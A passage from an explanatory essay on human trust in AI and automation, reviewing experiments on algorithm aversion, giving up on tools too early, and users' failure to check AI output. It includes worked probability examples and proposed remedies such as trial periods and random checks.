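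*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, by Basu, Dennis and colleagues, describes investment experts who come close to this pattern. It used two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews to examine how experts in financial technology respond to advice from an AI. The advice had a significant effect on their evaluations only when it recommended against an investment.

The experts judged investments partly by explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and partly by tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. They believed that AI was good at using explicit knowledge but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge. Because an investment can fail on explicit criteria alone, they thought the AI could be right to reject one without tacit knowledge, but would need both kinds to recommend one correctly. When it advised them to invest, they therefore looked closely at the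 tacit criteria themselves and often came to a different view. Basu and colleagues did not find the same asymmetry when the advice came from a human, so they rule out a general fear of losses as the explanation.

The four studies concern how experts respond to advice, not what they learn from it over the years. But the pattern suggests that the AI has the most influence when it recommends against an investment, which is also when the fund gets the least evidence about whether the AI was right. If the expert agrees, the fund doesn't invest and has no return of its own to check the recommendation against.

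Suppose a fund looks at 1,000 companies, 100 of which would be good investments. A very cautious AI recommends 50 of the good ones and 20 of the 900 others. The fund's experts accept all the AI's rejections and examine only the 70 companies it recommended. They invest in 40 good ones and 4 bad ones, so 91% of the fund's investments do well. These results don't show that the AI rejected half of the good companies. To find that out, the fund would have to invest in some of the rejected companies or track how they did.

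The experts' doubts about the AI would also be hard to correct. If they reject a company the AI recommended after examining it, they don't see whether their tacit judgment was better than the AI's. If they invest and the company does well, they can credit their own examination. They could find out whether the AI was good at judging the tacit criteria only by investing in some of the companies that it recommended and they would have rejected.

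## Giving up on an AI tool too early

A chatbot that someone has stopped using gives her nothing new to judge, unlike the machine in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. If its first answers happen to be bad, she trusts it less and uses it less, so she sees fewer new results and may keep her low opinion for years. In the earlier example, 36% of users dropped a better tool this way within two tries.

Experiments support the early part of this sequence fairly well. People often trust and use an algorithm less after they see it fail. There is much less evidence that they stay away because they no longer see its results.

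### What operators believe about automation they aren't using

Engineers met this problem in factories and control rooms, where an operator can leave a process to the automation or run it by hand. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built a mathematical model of that choice. Their operator has a belief about how capable the automation is. If she can see how it performs, her belief moves part of the way toward its true capability, C:

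new belief = old belief + (1/b₁)(C − old belief)

If she can't see how it performs, her belief moves part of the way back to where it started:

new belief = old belief + (1/b₀)(initial belief − old belief)

Both b₁ and b₀ are at least 1. A clear display means a small b₁, and when b₁ = 1 she learns the true capability at once. The larger b₀ is, the more slowly she returns to her initial belief.

People can judge some kinds of automation without using them. Air traffic controllers, for example, can watch how well a radar works even when they don't accept its information. But people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by using it. Similarly, someone who has closed her account with an AI tool can no longer see how well it performs.

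In this model, a low opinion of unused automation drifts back toward the initial belief, whereas in the usual hot stove models it would stay the same.

But the drift can be slow, and two other features of the model add to the delay. First, her trust lags behind her belief, because each new value of trust is a weighted average of the old value and her current belief, plus a random fluctuation. Her confidence in her own control follows the same kind of rule. Second, she switches to manual control only when her trust falls below her self-confidence by more than a margin θ, and switches back only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than θ.

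Suppose her self-confidence stays at 0.5 and θ is 0.27, the value Gao and Lee used. She stops using the automation when her trust drops below 0.23 and starts again when it rises above 0.77. She began with a belief of 0.9, but a series of faults has lowered both her belief and her trust to 0.2. Someone then repairs the automation, which brings its capability back to 0.9. If she can see this happen, with b₁ = 2, she will return after about 5 steps. If she can't, with b₀ = 50, it will take about 85. (These figures leave out the random fluctuations, which would usually bring her back sooner.)

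If her initial belief had been only 0.7, it could recover completely and still be too low for her to switch back, unless a random fluctuation pushed her over the margin. A person can therefore keep avoiding a tool long after she has stopped thinking badly of it.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. But every trial began under automatic control, so operators kept seeing how the automation performed, and Gao and Lee treated its performance as always visible. The data therefore don't test what people believe about automation they can't observe. The value of b₀ also made little difference to the fit.

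The slow return to unseen automation comes from a simulation. Gao and Lee suggest this slow return could explain why earlier experiments disagreed. In one, trust in a pump's automatic control did not fully recover when the control became more reliable, while in others people promptly went back to repaired automation. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

### Ignoring an equation before it makes a mistake

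People can also neglect a good tool without having had a bad experience with it. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to predict whether prospective jurors, who were real respondents to an American survey, supported a terminally ill patient's right to end their own life. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking, attendance at religious services and view of premarital sex. They could click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which they knew had been right for 77% of the people used to build it. The equation was right for 74% of new people.

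In the first experiment, with 114 students, those who had the button clicked it on only 30% to 43% of the final test cases. They got about 65% of these cases right, compared with about 62% for students without the equation. They could have done better with less work by copying the equation's answer every time.

Afterwards, Sieck and Arkes asked students how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. On average, students who had received feedback in training estimated 49%, and students who had received none estimated 61%. The true figure was about 25% for both groups. Sieck and Arkes attribute the students' neglect of the equation mainly to this overconfidence, though students who disliked statistics also consulted it less.

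The button did create an unusual kind of selective evidence. Students in the feedback group learned every juror's real opinion during training, but they saw the equation's prediction only if they clicked. A student who rarely clicked therefore couldn't discover that the equation predicted better than she did.

The third experiment makes it unlikely that bad first results caused the neglect. Its 75 students had no access to the equation until the final test, and nobody told them during the test whether it was right. The control group still looked at it in only 48% of cases. Before the test, the other group had to answer detailed questions about how far their confidence exceeded their accuracy. They learned from this that they were less accurate than they had thought, but learned nothing about the equation. They looked at the equation in 68% of cases and got 68% of the cases right, compared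 with 64% for the control group.

A second experiment, with 148 paid participants, comes closer to providing the missing evidence. Every 40 training cases, some participants had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They needed to know its predictions to answer, and they looked at it often during training. They also consulted it more in the later test, when nobody asked this question, although they remained as overconfident as before. They may have learned that the equation was useful, or simply become used to it.

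Experience with a tool may not be enough to keep people using it. Sieck and Arkes describe a study in which emergency room doctors had to use an aid for diagnosing heart disease. When its use became voluntary, doctors used it for only 2.8% of patients.

### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested what happens when people see an algorithm's results before they decide whether to rely on it. In the first of five studies, 361 participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw how good their own forecasts were, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students.

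People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it outperformed them. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both the model's results and their own saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, participants who had seen the model do better were still clearly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

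In the first study, participants' confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale after they saw its errors, while seeing their own errors hardly changed their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans who make the same mistakes.

Part of this loss of confidence was justified. In a study where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of 50 states perfectly. Those who had seen only the model's results expected about 15. The true number was 6. Seeing the errors made their beliefs more accurate, but their choices got worse. Most people who were equally confident in the model and themselves chose to rely on themselves.

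This is not the hot stove effect, because participants got their evidence before they chose, and many of them saw exactly how both methods had performed. They then made one decision and received no further feedback. The experiments show that errors can drive people away from an algorithm, but not whether people would have come back if they had kept seeing its results.

### Rejecting advice again and again

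Testing whether rejection persists requires an experiment in which people decide many times. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had students play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against another person. An algorithm advised 88 of the players, who made a provisional choice in each round, saw its recommendation and then decided whether to follow it. The table shows how often they rejected the advice in the next round.

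| What happened in this round | After following the advice | After rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

After a loss, players who had followed the advice were more likely to reject the next recommendation. Players who had rejected the advice tended to reject it again after a win or a draw, and reconsidered only after a loss.

Some players rejected more advice than others throughout the game, which would make rejection look persistent in the table even if nobody reacted to earlier rounds. Gill and colleagues therefore also compared each player's decisions with that player's decisions in other rounds. Winning or drawing after rejecting advice still made players more likely to reject it again.

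Missing evidence can't explain this, because the opponent's move showed each player what the other choice would have brought, whether or not she had followed the advice. Players often disregarded this information. After a win, the result of the other choice didn't affect what they did next. After rejecting contrary advice and losing, they still tended to reject it again, unless the algorithm's choice would have won.

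A single round also contained very little information about the algorithm. Following its advice every time would have raised a player's chance of winning from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered her chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. Suppose she wonders whether the advice helps this much or not at all. A win after following it should multiply the odds that it helps by 35.2/30.8, or 1.14, and a loss by 30.6/35.3, or 0.87. She would need many rounds to justify a firm opinion either way.

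Players who saw more bad recommendations in the first 20 rounds rejected more contrary advice in the remaining 30 (a correlation of 0.31), and those who saw more good advice in the first five rounds rejected less later (−0.29). This could be a lasting effect of first impressions. But advice against a predictable opponent is good both early and late, so some players may have been reacting sensibly to the advice they were still getting.

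In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska gave 212 people three made-up stories about someone buying an airline ticket, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. In each story, the person either followed or rejected advice from an AI or a human expert, and the decision turned out badly. Participants were much more willing to use the adviser again if the person in the story had rejected the advice.

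This may not contradict the idea that rejection leads to more rejection, because participants may just have preferred an adviser who was right. In every story, the person either followed bad advice or rejected good advice. To separate the effect of rejecting advice from the effect of the advice being right, the researchers would also have needed stories in which someone followed good advice or rejected bad advice. Participants also learned how the rejected advice would have worked out, which people who ignore an AI's advice in real life often don't.

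People in the study were more willing overall to return to a human expert than to an AI. The researchers had predicted that bad advice would discourage people from returning to an AI more than from returning to a human expert, but they did not find this difference.

### Coming back after a bad start

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had participants forecast a river's water level over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. Some believed the adviser was an algorithm and others believed it was a human expert, but the advice was the same. The first piece of advice was very bad, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. All the later advice was good.

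Leffrang and colleagues found, in a final sample of 87 people, that participants' use of the algorithm's advice fell no more than their use of the expert's immediately after the mistake. Over the following rounds, participants relied increasingly on the algorithm, more so than on the expert.

In this experiment, participants could easily start relying on the adviser again after a bad forecast. They saw its forecast in every round before deciding how much to use it, and they learned the true water level however much they had relied on it. Each forecast also came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so one terrible forecast was not their only evidence. And they could move just a little toward the advice, whereas the participants of Dietvorst and colleagues had to choose one method for all ten forecasts.

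We would expect this recovery under the hot stove effect when people keep getting evidence. But this isn't a test of the effect, because no group had to continue without seeing how ignored advice performed. The results could also mean that people don't judge algorithms very harshly in water-level forecasting.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would hold the AI's errors fixed and vary only whether people see the results of advice they don't use. Everyone would answer the same 20 questions. The AI is wrong on questions 1, 6, 11 and 16 and right on the rest, so it is right 80% of the time. Participants know from practice that they get 60% right alone. They must use the AI on the first question. On each later question, they decide before seeing its answer whether to use it or work alone.

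One group sees the AI's answer only when it uses the AI. The other group also sees what the AI would have said, and whether it was right, after each question it answers alone. For the first group, the AI's answers to those questions must be hidden along with the correct answers, because a participant who saw the AI's answer could later find the correct one elsewhere and work out whether the AI was right.

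Someone who judges the AI by the errors she has seen will think it is useless after the first question, so she will work alone. If the results of unused advice stay hidden, her estimate remains at 0%. If she sees them, what she thinks at the end depends on how heavily she weighs errors:

| How much an error counts, compared with a success | Her final score for the AI if unused results are hidden | Her final score if she sees them |
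|---|---|---|
| The same | 0% | 80% |
| Twice as much | 0% | 67% |
| Three times as much | 0% | 57% |

If errors count the same or twice as much, she will end up preferring the AI to working alone, but only if she sees the results of advice she didn't use. Otherwise, the missing evidence keeps her away. If errors count three times as much, she rates the AI below her own 60% even with a complete record, so she avoids it in either group. People who count errors double matter most here, because they judge the AI harshly but would still return to it if they saw all its results.

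The experiment should give half of each group a lucky start by moving the errors to questions 5, 10, 15 and 20, keeping the total number of errors the same. If missing evidence matters, the difference between people with lucky and unlucky starts should last much longer when the results of unused advice are hidden. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on whether people generally like or distrust AI.

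Telling some participants that the same answers come from a person would show whether they judge machines more harshly. The researchers should also ask everyone afterwards how often the unused advice was right. Players in the study by Gill and colleagues ignored much of the information they could see about the option they hadn't chosen. If participants in this experiment did the same, the two groups might behave alike because people didn't notice the extra information, rather than because errors had left them unable to judge the advice fairly.

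### One verdict for many kinds of work

Gao and Lee represent the capability of automation with a single number, which they acknowledge is too simple for complex systems. It is especially unsuitable for a chatbot, which may be good at editing letters but bad at counting the words in them. Someone who tries a chatbot on one kind of work can easily use that experience to judge how well it does every other kind.

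Suppose a tool is reliable at eight of the ten kinds of work someone does and useless at the other two. If she first tries it on a kind chosen at random, there is a 20% chance that the tool can't do it. If she judges each kind separately, she loses nothing by giving up on that one. But if she gives up on the tool entirely because of that one failure, she loses its help with the eight kinds it does well. As in the experiments on false rules, she gets no sign of her mistake.

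Carry-over between tasks can also help. Someone who gives up on a chatbot for legal questions but still uses it to translate emails continues to see what it can do. If its translations improve noticeably, she may try a legal question again. The risk is greatest for people who have only one use for the tool or who stop using it altogether.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs on their own, give users fewer results to judge than chatbots do. A person might ask a chatbot 100 questions in a week but give an agent only five jobs. If both succeed 80% of the time, about 6% of users will see the agent succeed on fewer than three of the five jobs, while almost nobody will see the chatbot succeed on fewer than 60 of the 100 questions. A failed job may also take hours to undo, so it can be sensible to stop after only a few bad results.

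### When the model has changed

An accurate low opinion of an AI tool can become outdated, because companies often replace the models behind their products within months. Suppose a tool succeeded on 50% of someone's tasks in January, when her old method succeeded on 60%. She tested the tool enough to measure this accurately, and she was right to stop using it. By July, the company has replaced the model with one that succeeds on 80%. If she still avoids the tool because of her January tests, she will succeed on 20 fewer tasks in every 100 than she would with it.

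People who overrate a tool and still use it will encounter the new model automatically, and they may notice if it is worse than the old one. Someone who has stopped using the tool might hear about the new model only from a colleague or an advertisement, and she may remember that people praised the old one too.

This resembles Gao and Lee's simulation, in which the automation recovered while operators were controlling the process by hand. Under their rule for automation that operators can't observe, her belief would move toward what she thought before she first tried the tool, rather than toward what the new model can do. If she had expected little from AI at first, she would come to expect little again.

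Large samples and careful judgment improve her estimate of the model she tested, but they don't protect against this problem, and they may make her more confident that she knows what the tool can do. So when someone says that a chatbot is bad at her work, it helps to know which model she used and when.

### What surveys and usage logs can show

Surveys can show how many people tried an AI tool and stopped, and what reasons they give. But a person who says the tool was unreliable may be right. To show that she gave up too early, researchers would need to know how well the tool would have done on the tasks she later did without it. She can't tell them this, because she never saw the tool attempt those tasks.

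Usage logs can show whether people who got a bad answer in their first session were less likely to return. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the bad answer made them leave. People with harder tasks get more bad answers and may also have less use for the tool. Others may leave because they finished a project or moved to a competing product. The logs also wouldn't record work people did without the tool.

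A company could learn more by randomly assigning new users to models with different error rates. If users of the worse model quit more often, the errors must have contributed. The company could then switch everyone to the better model without telling them. The hot stove effect predicts that many people who had quit would stay away, while those who had kept using the worse model would form a better opinion of the tool.

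But people who judge errors harshly might stay away too. To separate the two explanations, the company could message two groups of people who had left, and show only one group how the better model handles their current work. Both groups should get a message because a reminder alone might bring some people back. If more people return from the group that sees the results, missing evidence was part of what kept them away.

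## Accepting AI output without checking it

In the hot stove models, people stop trusting a bad tool because they see it fail. But people can use AI output for months without learning how good it is, because they don't notice many of its errors.

Users never notice some errors, such as a point missing from a summary that nobody compares with the original. They may notice others late, such as a wrong spreadsheet formula that they find at the end of the year, after they have accepted several hundred other outputs and forgotten who wrote the formula. An error can also affect someone else without the user hearing about it, as when a colleague takes over a program and spends a weekend looking for a bug in code the user accepted.

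In these conditions, high opinions can outlast low ones. An employee who distrusts an AI tool but has to use it will read its output closely, so she will soon notice if it is better than she thought. A colleague who trusts it reads little of the output and finds few mistakes. This reversal of the hot stove effect occurs only if errors are hard to notice without checking, people check less as their trust grows, and doubters keep using the tool. Doubters who stop using it will keep their low opinions too.

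### How many errors a user notices

Suppose a share e of an AI's outputs contain an error. The user checks a share c of them, chosen at random, and a check finds an error that is there with probability d. Then:

share of outputs in which she notices an error = e × c × d

If the error rate is 10%, and a user checks 20% of outputs and finds half of the errors in those, she notices an error in 1% of all outputs. Out of 100 outputs, 10 contain an error. The 20 she checks include 2 of these on average, and she finds 1.

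Her opinion of the AI then depends on how she counts the 80 outputs she didn't check.

| How she counts | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked outputs as correct | 1 − ecd | 99% |
| Only the outputs she checked | 1 − ed | 95% |
| With every error known | 1 − e | 90% |

Counting unchecked outputs as correct is a case of constructivist coding. Leaving them out is better, but she still overrates the AI because she counts the errors her checks missed as correct work. The share she checks doesn't appear in the second formula, so she would still put the AI's accuracy at 95% if she checked all 100 outputs in the same way. To get the true error rate, she would have to divide 5% by the chance that her check finds an error when there is one, which she probably doesn't know.

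People can miss an AI's error even when they already have the right answer. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which people made a judgment, saw an AI's advice and then decided. When people had started with the right answer and the AI advised a wrong one, participants who judged art kept their answer 67% of the time on average. Participants in a dermatology study, who had an average of 15.5 years of experience in the field, kept theirs 85% of the time. Someone who reads a summary without knowing the original has no earlier answer to compare it with.

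People usually check the outputs that look wrong rather than a random sample. If she checks the 20 outputs that look most suspicious and they contain 5 of the 10 errors, she will find 2 or 3 of them, and the AI will look slightly worse than it is. Checking this way catches errors only if they look suspicious, and a fluent summary with a missing paragraph doesn't.

Some errors also come to light without a check. If a share s of the errors she didn't catch surface on their own, she notices an error in this share of outputs:

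e × [cd + (1 − cd)s]

She learns of about 3 of the 10 errors if s = 20%, and about 8 if s = 80%, which might be true of code that usually crashes when it is wrong. Overtrust is therefore a smaller problem where mistakes usually become obvious on their own, provided she hears about them and remembers that the AI made them.

### How rising trust reduces checking

Now suppose that instead of checking a fixed share of outputs, she adjusts the share after every 100 outputs, setting it to twice the error rate she expects. At first she correctly expects an error rate of 10%, so she checks 20 of the first 100 outputs.

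If she counts unchecked outputs as correct, this is what happens on average:

| Outputs | Error rate she expects | Outputs she checks | Errors | Errors she notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Second 100 | 1% | 2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Third 100 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 10 | 0.01 |

Her estimate of the error rate was accurate at first, but using the tool made it inaccurate. With each batch, the error rate she expects falls to a tenth of its previous value. More generally, if she checks a share of outputs equal to k times the error rate she expects, each batch multiplies that expected rate by e × d × k, as long as she isn't yet checking everything. Here that is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.1. To stop the decline, k would have to be at least 20, which means she would check every output even when she expected errors in only 5% of them.

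She does better if she counts only the outputs she checked. On average, she will then expect an error rate of 5% and check 10 outputs in every 100. But there is a 36% chance that she happens to find no errors in her first 20 checks. If she assumes that this is the true error rate, she will stop checking. If she always relies only on her latest batch, the chance that she has stopped checking after 200 outputs is about two in three.

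Bad luck has the opposite effect. A user who happens to find three errors in her first 20 checks will check 30 of the next 100 outputs, and the larger sample will probably show her that she was too pessimistic. Users' opinions of the AI therefore end up too high on average, as Denrell's result about sample sizes implies.

A user who has nearly stopped checking is also unlikely to notice if the tool gets worse. Suppose the error rate triples to 30% when she checks only 2% of outputs. She would notice an average of 0.3 errors per 100 outputs, down from 1 when she began, and would conclude from those errors that the tool had improved.

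### Pilots who stop watching the gauges

Long before chatbots existed, aviation psychologists studied how people use automation without checking it. In the 1990s, Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, described an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map and responding to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

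The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students still followed 3.92 of these on average.

Overestimating the aid's reliability can't explain this, because students on average thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who believed more strongly that it improved their accuracy or relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. People may therefore stop checking because they feel the job is no longer theirs, even if they know the machine makes mistakes. The model above leaves out this possibility, because in it checking depends only on the error rate a user expects.

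Keeping the symbol on the target also took most of the students' attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such studies and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and practice alone did not prevent it.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka had some work in pairs, told some that they must verify the aid's instructions, and added "Verify" to the instructions some saw. None of these measures reduced the number of wrong instructions the students followed. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced that number from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

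### Advisers who sound sure

The flight experiments compare people who had an aid with people who had none. To test whether trust itself reduces checking, researchers must raise some people's trust in an adviser without making the adviser better. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) did this in *Cheap talk and credibility* by varying how confident the adviser sounded.

In the second study, 377 people estimated the weights of five strangers from photographs. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who was either right about all five or wrong about all five. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure of their estimates and others only about 30%, regardless of whether they were right. The researchers measured influence by how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the advice, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (fully adopting the advice).

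| Feedback about the adviser | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, participants moved further toward advisers who were right, and the difference between confident and unsure advisers was not statistically significant. Without feedback, how far participants moved didn't depend on whether the adviser was right, but it depended heavily on the adviser's confidence.

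When feedback was for sale, participants bought it about 22% of the time. On average, they bought it 0.63 times out of five when the adviser sounded confident and 1.58 times when the adviser sounded unsure. They checked inaccurate advisers no more often than accurate ones. In terms of the model above, the adviser's confidence lowered the share of advice that people checked without lowering the error rate.

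Some participants may have declined to buy feedback because they planned to ignore the adviser. Participants who never bought feedback rated their advisers as less credible than buyers did. But they still moved about twice as far toward confident advice as toward unsure advice (0.83 against 0.42), so their doubts did not stop the advice from influencing them.

The participants read their advice on a screen, as people read a chatbot's answers, though nobody told them it came from a machine. If the result also holds for chatbots, one that words its guesses as firmly as its facts will discourage people from checking the answers that need it.

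### Whether seen errors bring checking back

If trust reduces checking, noticing an error should increase checking again. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 people operating a simulated process plant. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. During training, some participants saw the aid fail to raise an alarm, while the researchers only told the others that it might fail.

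Participants who had experienced missed alarms later watched for faults more carefully and overlooked fewer of them. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more than other participants did, and they followed wrong diagnoses just as often. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect, but it suggests that people who experience an error resume checking mainly for errors of the same kind. For example, a lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case might look up every case it cites from then on, but still not check its summaries of contracts against the contracts themselves.

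*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a related 2008 experiment in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Trattner develops a mathematical model of how trust affects checking and how checking affects what people learn. In the model, people practise judging whether evidence supports a claim. They see an AI's verdict, give their own, and then read a correct explanation from another source.

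In the model, someone who has been told how often the AI is right combines this figure with what she has seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + number of verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + number of verdicts seen)

The statement carries as much weight with her as κ verdicts. She is less likely to check the evidence the more reliable she thinks the AI is and the more effort checking takes, and more likely to check if she is confident in her own judgment. If the task can't be done without examining the evidence, she always checks.

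Trattner simulated this model with 1,000 sets of assumed values. No real people took part. The simulated people checked the following shares of claims on average:

| Condition | Share of claims checked |
|---|---|
| The task requires a check | 100% |
| The AI errs as often as people have heard it does | 57% |
| People have heard that the AI errs, but it never does | 40% |
| People have heard that the AI is always right, and it is | 16% |

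These figures follow from the assumptions, and Trattner states that they are not evidence of how people behave. They illustrate why a warning might wear off. Each correct verdict makes the AI seem more reliable, so people give less weight to a stated error rate unless they encounter errors that confirm it.

Trattner's simulated people always find out about those errors, because a correct explanation follows every claim. The equation gives a different result when people miss errors. Suppose the user from the earlier example knows that the AI is right 90% of the time and gives that knowledge the weight of 10 verdicts (κ = 10). After 100 outputs with full feedback, she still perceives the AI as 90% reliable. If she notices only one error and counts the unchecked outputs as correct, her estimate rises to (9 + 99)/(10 + 100), or 98%. Someone who noticed none of the errors would be unable to tell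 this AI from one that never errs. In the simulation, people check 57% of claims when the AI errs and 40% when it never does.

People who check less may also get worse at checking. In the simulation, people who had to check claims scored a median of 5.8 percentage points higher on new claims 90 days later, without the AI, than people who could copy the verdicts of an AI that was always right. Trattner cites a study of real people in which an AI helped participants judge claims while they had it, but their accuracy without it fell over four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline. If it did, people who check less would also be less likely to find an error each time they check. A user whose checks find a quarter of errors instead of half would notice half as many, and could easily conclude that the AI had improved.

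### When the AI gets worse partway through

Researchers can measure how quickly people who have learned to rely on an AI adjust when its quality suddenly drops. Liu examined this using data from a 100-person experiment, published by Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*. For each of 30 chess puzzles, participants chose a move alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the AI's suggestions fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth puzzle.

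| Puzzles | Share of final moves that were good |
|---|---|
| 11 to 20, before the drop | 70% |
| 21 to 25 | 21% |
| 26 to 30 | 33% |

The moves players chose before they saw the AI's suggestion showed no comparable drop, so the bad suggestions, rather than harder puzzles, must have caused most of the drop. Players improved somewhat over the last five puzzles, but only about 8% of those whose earlier results were good enough for a comparison got back to at least 90% of their earlier level.

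That last figure may understate how well people adjusted. Much of their earlier success came from good suggestions, so a player who immediately began ignoring the AI might still have done much worse than before. The data also show how well players performed, not whether they checked the suggestions. A player could have examined a bad suggestion carefully and still accepted it.

The simple loop from trust to checking leaves out people's confidence in themselves. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a summary of the research behind the chess data, reports that poor performance by the AI lowered this self-confidence, which drove whether people accepted its suggestions. Someone who blames herself for a bad result has less reason to check the AI next time.

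The chess players received feedback as they went along but still did badly for at least five puzzles. People whose AI starts making silent errors would have less to alert them, so they would probably take longer to adjust. This experiment can't show how much longer, because every player got feedback.

### When skipping checks makes sense

People who skip checks may be making a reasonable choice. Checking takes time, and some errors do little harm. If an undetected error costs L and a check costs K, a check is worth its cost when:

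e × d × L > K

Suppose a check takes 6 minutes and an undetected error wastes 60 minutes. If 10% of outputs contain an error and a check catches half of them, a check prevents an error 5% of the time, which saves 3 minutes on average. This is less than the time the check takes, so the user is right not to check, despite the errors.

Skitka's first experiment supports this argument. The students with the aid watched the gauges less and missed more of the events it failed to announce, but they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with 84 for students without it. Similarly, participants in the study by Sah and colleagues had to give up one lottery ticket for feedback on one photograph, and could earn at most two from each photograph. With only five photographs to judge, many may have had good reason to keep their tickets.

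Checking becomes worthwhile if an error wastes 200 minutes, because a check then saves 10 minutes on average and takes 6. The user will see this only if she bases her estimate on the number of errors she finds per check, which is 1 in 20 in the example. This rate already allows for the errors her checks miss. If she instead divides the errors she finds by all 100 outputs, she will think that a check saves only 2 minutes, and she will stop checking.

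She may also count only her own losses. If a client loses 180 of the 200 minutes, a check takes her 6 minutes and saves her only 1 on average. Skipping it is then rational for her, even though it wastes time overall. She might not even know about the client's lost time, since people hear little about errors that affect someone else.

The calculation treats a check only as a way to catch an error in one output. But when the user learns the error rate from her own checks, each check also gives her evidence about whether the other outputs need checking.

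Suppose an AI tool has an error rate of either 10% or 2%, and the user thinks there is a 40% chance that it is 10%. Her checks find half of the errors, so a check finds an error 5% of the time with the worse tool and 1% of the time with the better one. She therefore expects a check to find an error 2.6% of the time and to save 5.2 minutes on average, which is less than the 6 minutes it takes. If she considers each output separately, she will never check anything or find out which tool she has.

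But suppose she expects to use the tool for 1,000 outputs and checks the first 50. On average, these checks take 40 minutes more than they save. If she finds at least two errors, she probably has the worse tool and should go on checking. She will find that many 72% of the time with the worse tool and 9% of the time with the better one. Each later check saves a net 4 minutes with the worse tool and loses a net 4 minutes with the better one. Over the remaining 950 outputs, she can expect to gain about 890 minutes from what she learned, compared with the 40 she lost on the first 50.

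The number of checks she needs depends on the costs and on how long she will use the tool. Spending 40 minutes learning about a chatbot makes no sense if she needs it for only one letter. Even with 1,000 outputs ahead, 28% of users with the worse tool would find fewer than two errors in their first 50 checks and stop checking. After that, they would learn of their mistake only if an error came to light without a check.

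## Ways to recover the missing evidence

The remedy depends on which evidence is missing. Someone who gave up on an AI tool needs to see it work on new tasks. Someone who accepts all its advice needs to find the errors already in her files, and an employer needs to know how the applicants she rejected would have done. The support for these remedies varies a lot.

| What is missing | Remedy | What supports it |
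|---|---|---|
| Results a user would have seen if she hadn't given up | A trial period of fixed length | Mathematical theory |
| Results from a new version of the tool | Scheduled retests | Mathematical theory |
| Results of advice that nobody used | Running the AI alongside the old method | Experiments on full feedback, mostly without AI |
| Errors in accepted output | Checks on a random sample | Sampling theory |
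| Errors that checks miss | Planted errors | A test with 12 experts who used an AI |
| Outcomes of rejected cases | Following up some of them, or estimating the rest | Sampling theory, and data on judges who had an algorithm's advice |

### Trial periods and retests

A trial of fixed length protects a user against bad luck at the start. In the earlier example, she drops a tool if its average is below 60%, the success rate of her old method. If she waits until she has completed ten tasks, this means five successes or fewer. If the tool's true success rate is 80%, the chance of this is:

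P(5 or fewer successes) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.8^i × 0.2^(10 − i), for i = 0 to 5, or about 3%

Judging the tool after every task would raise this to 41%. The table shows how the length of the trial affects her mistakes.

| Tasks in the trial | Chance of dropping an 80% tool | Chance of dropping a 70% tool | Chance of keeping a 40% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 16% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 15% | 17% |
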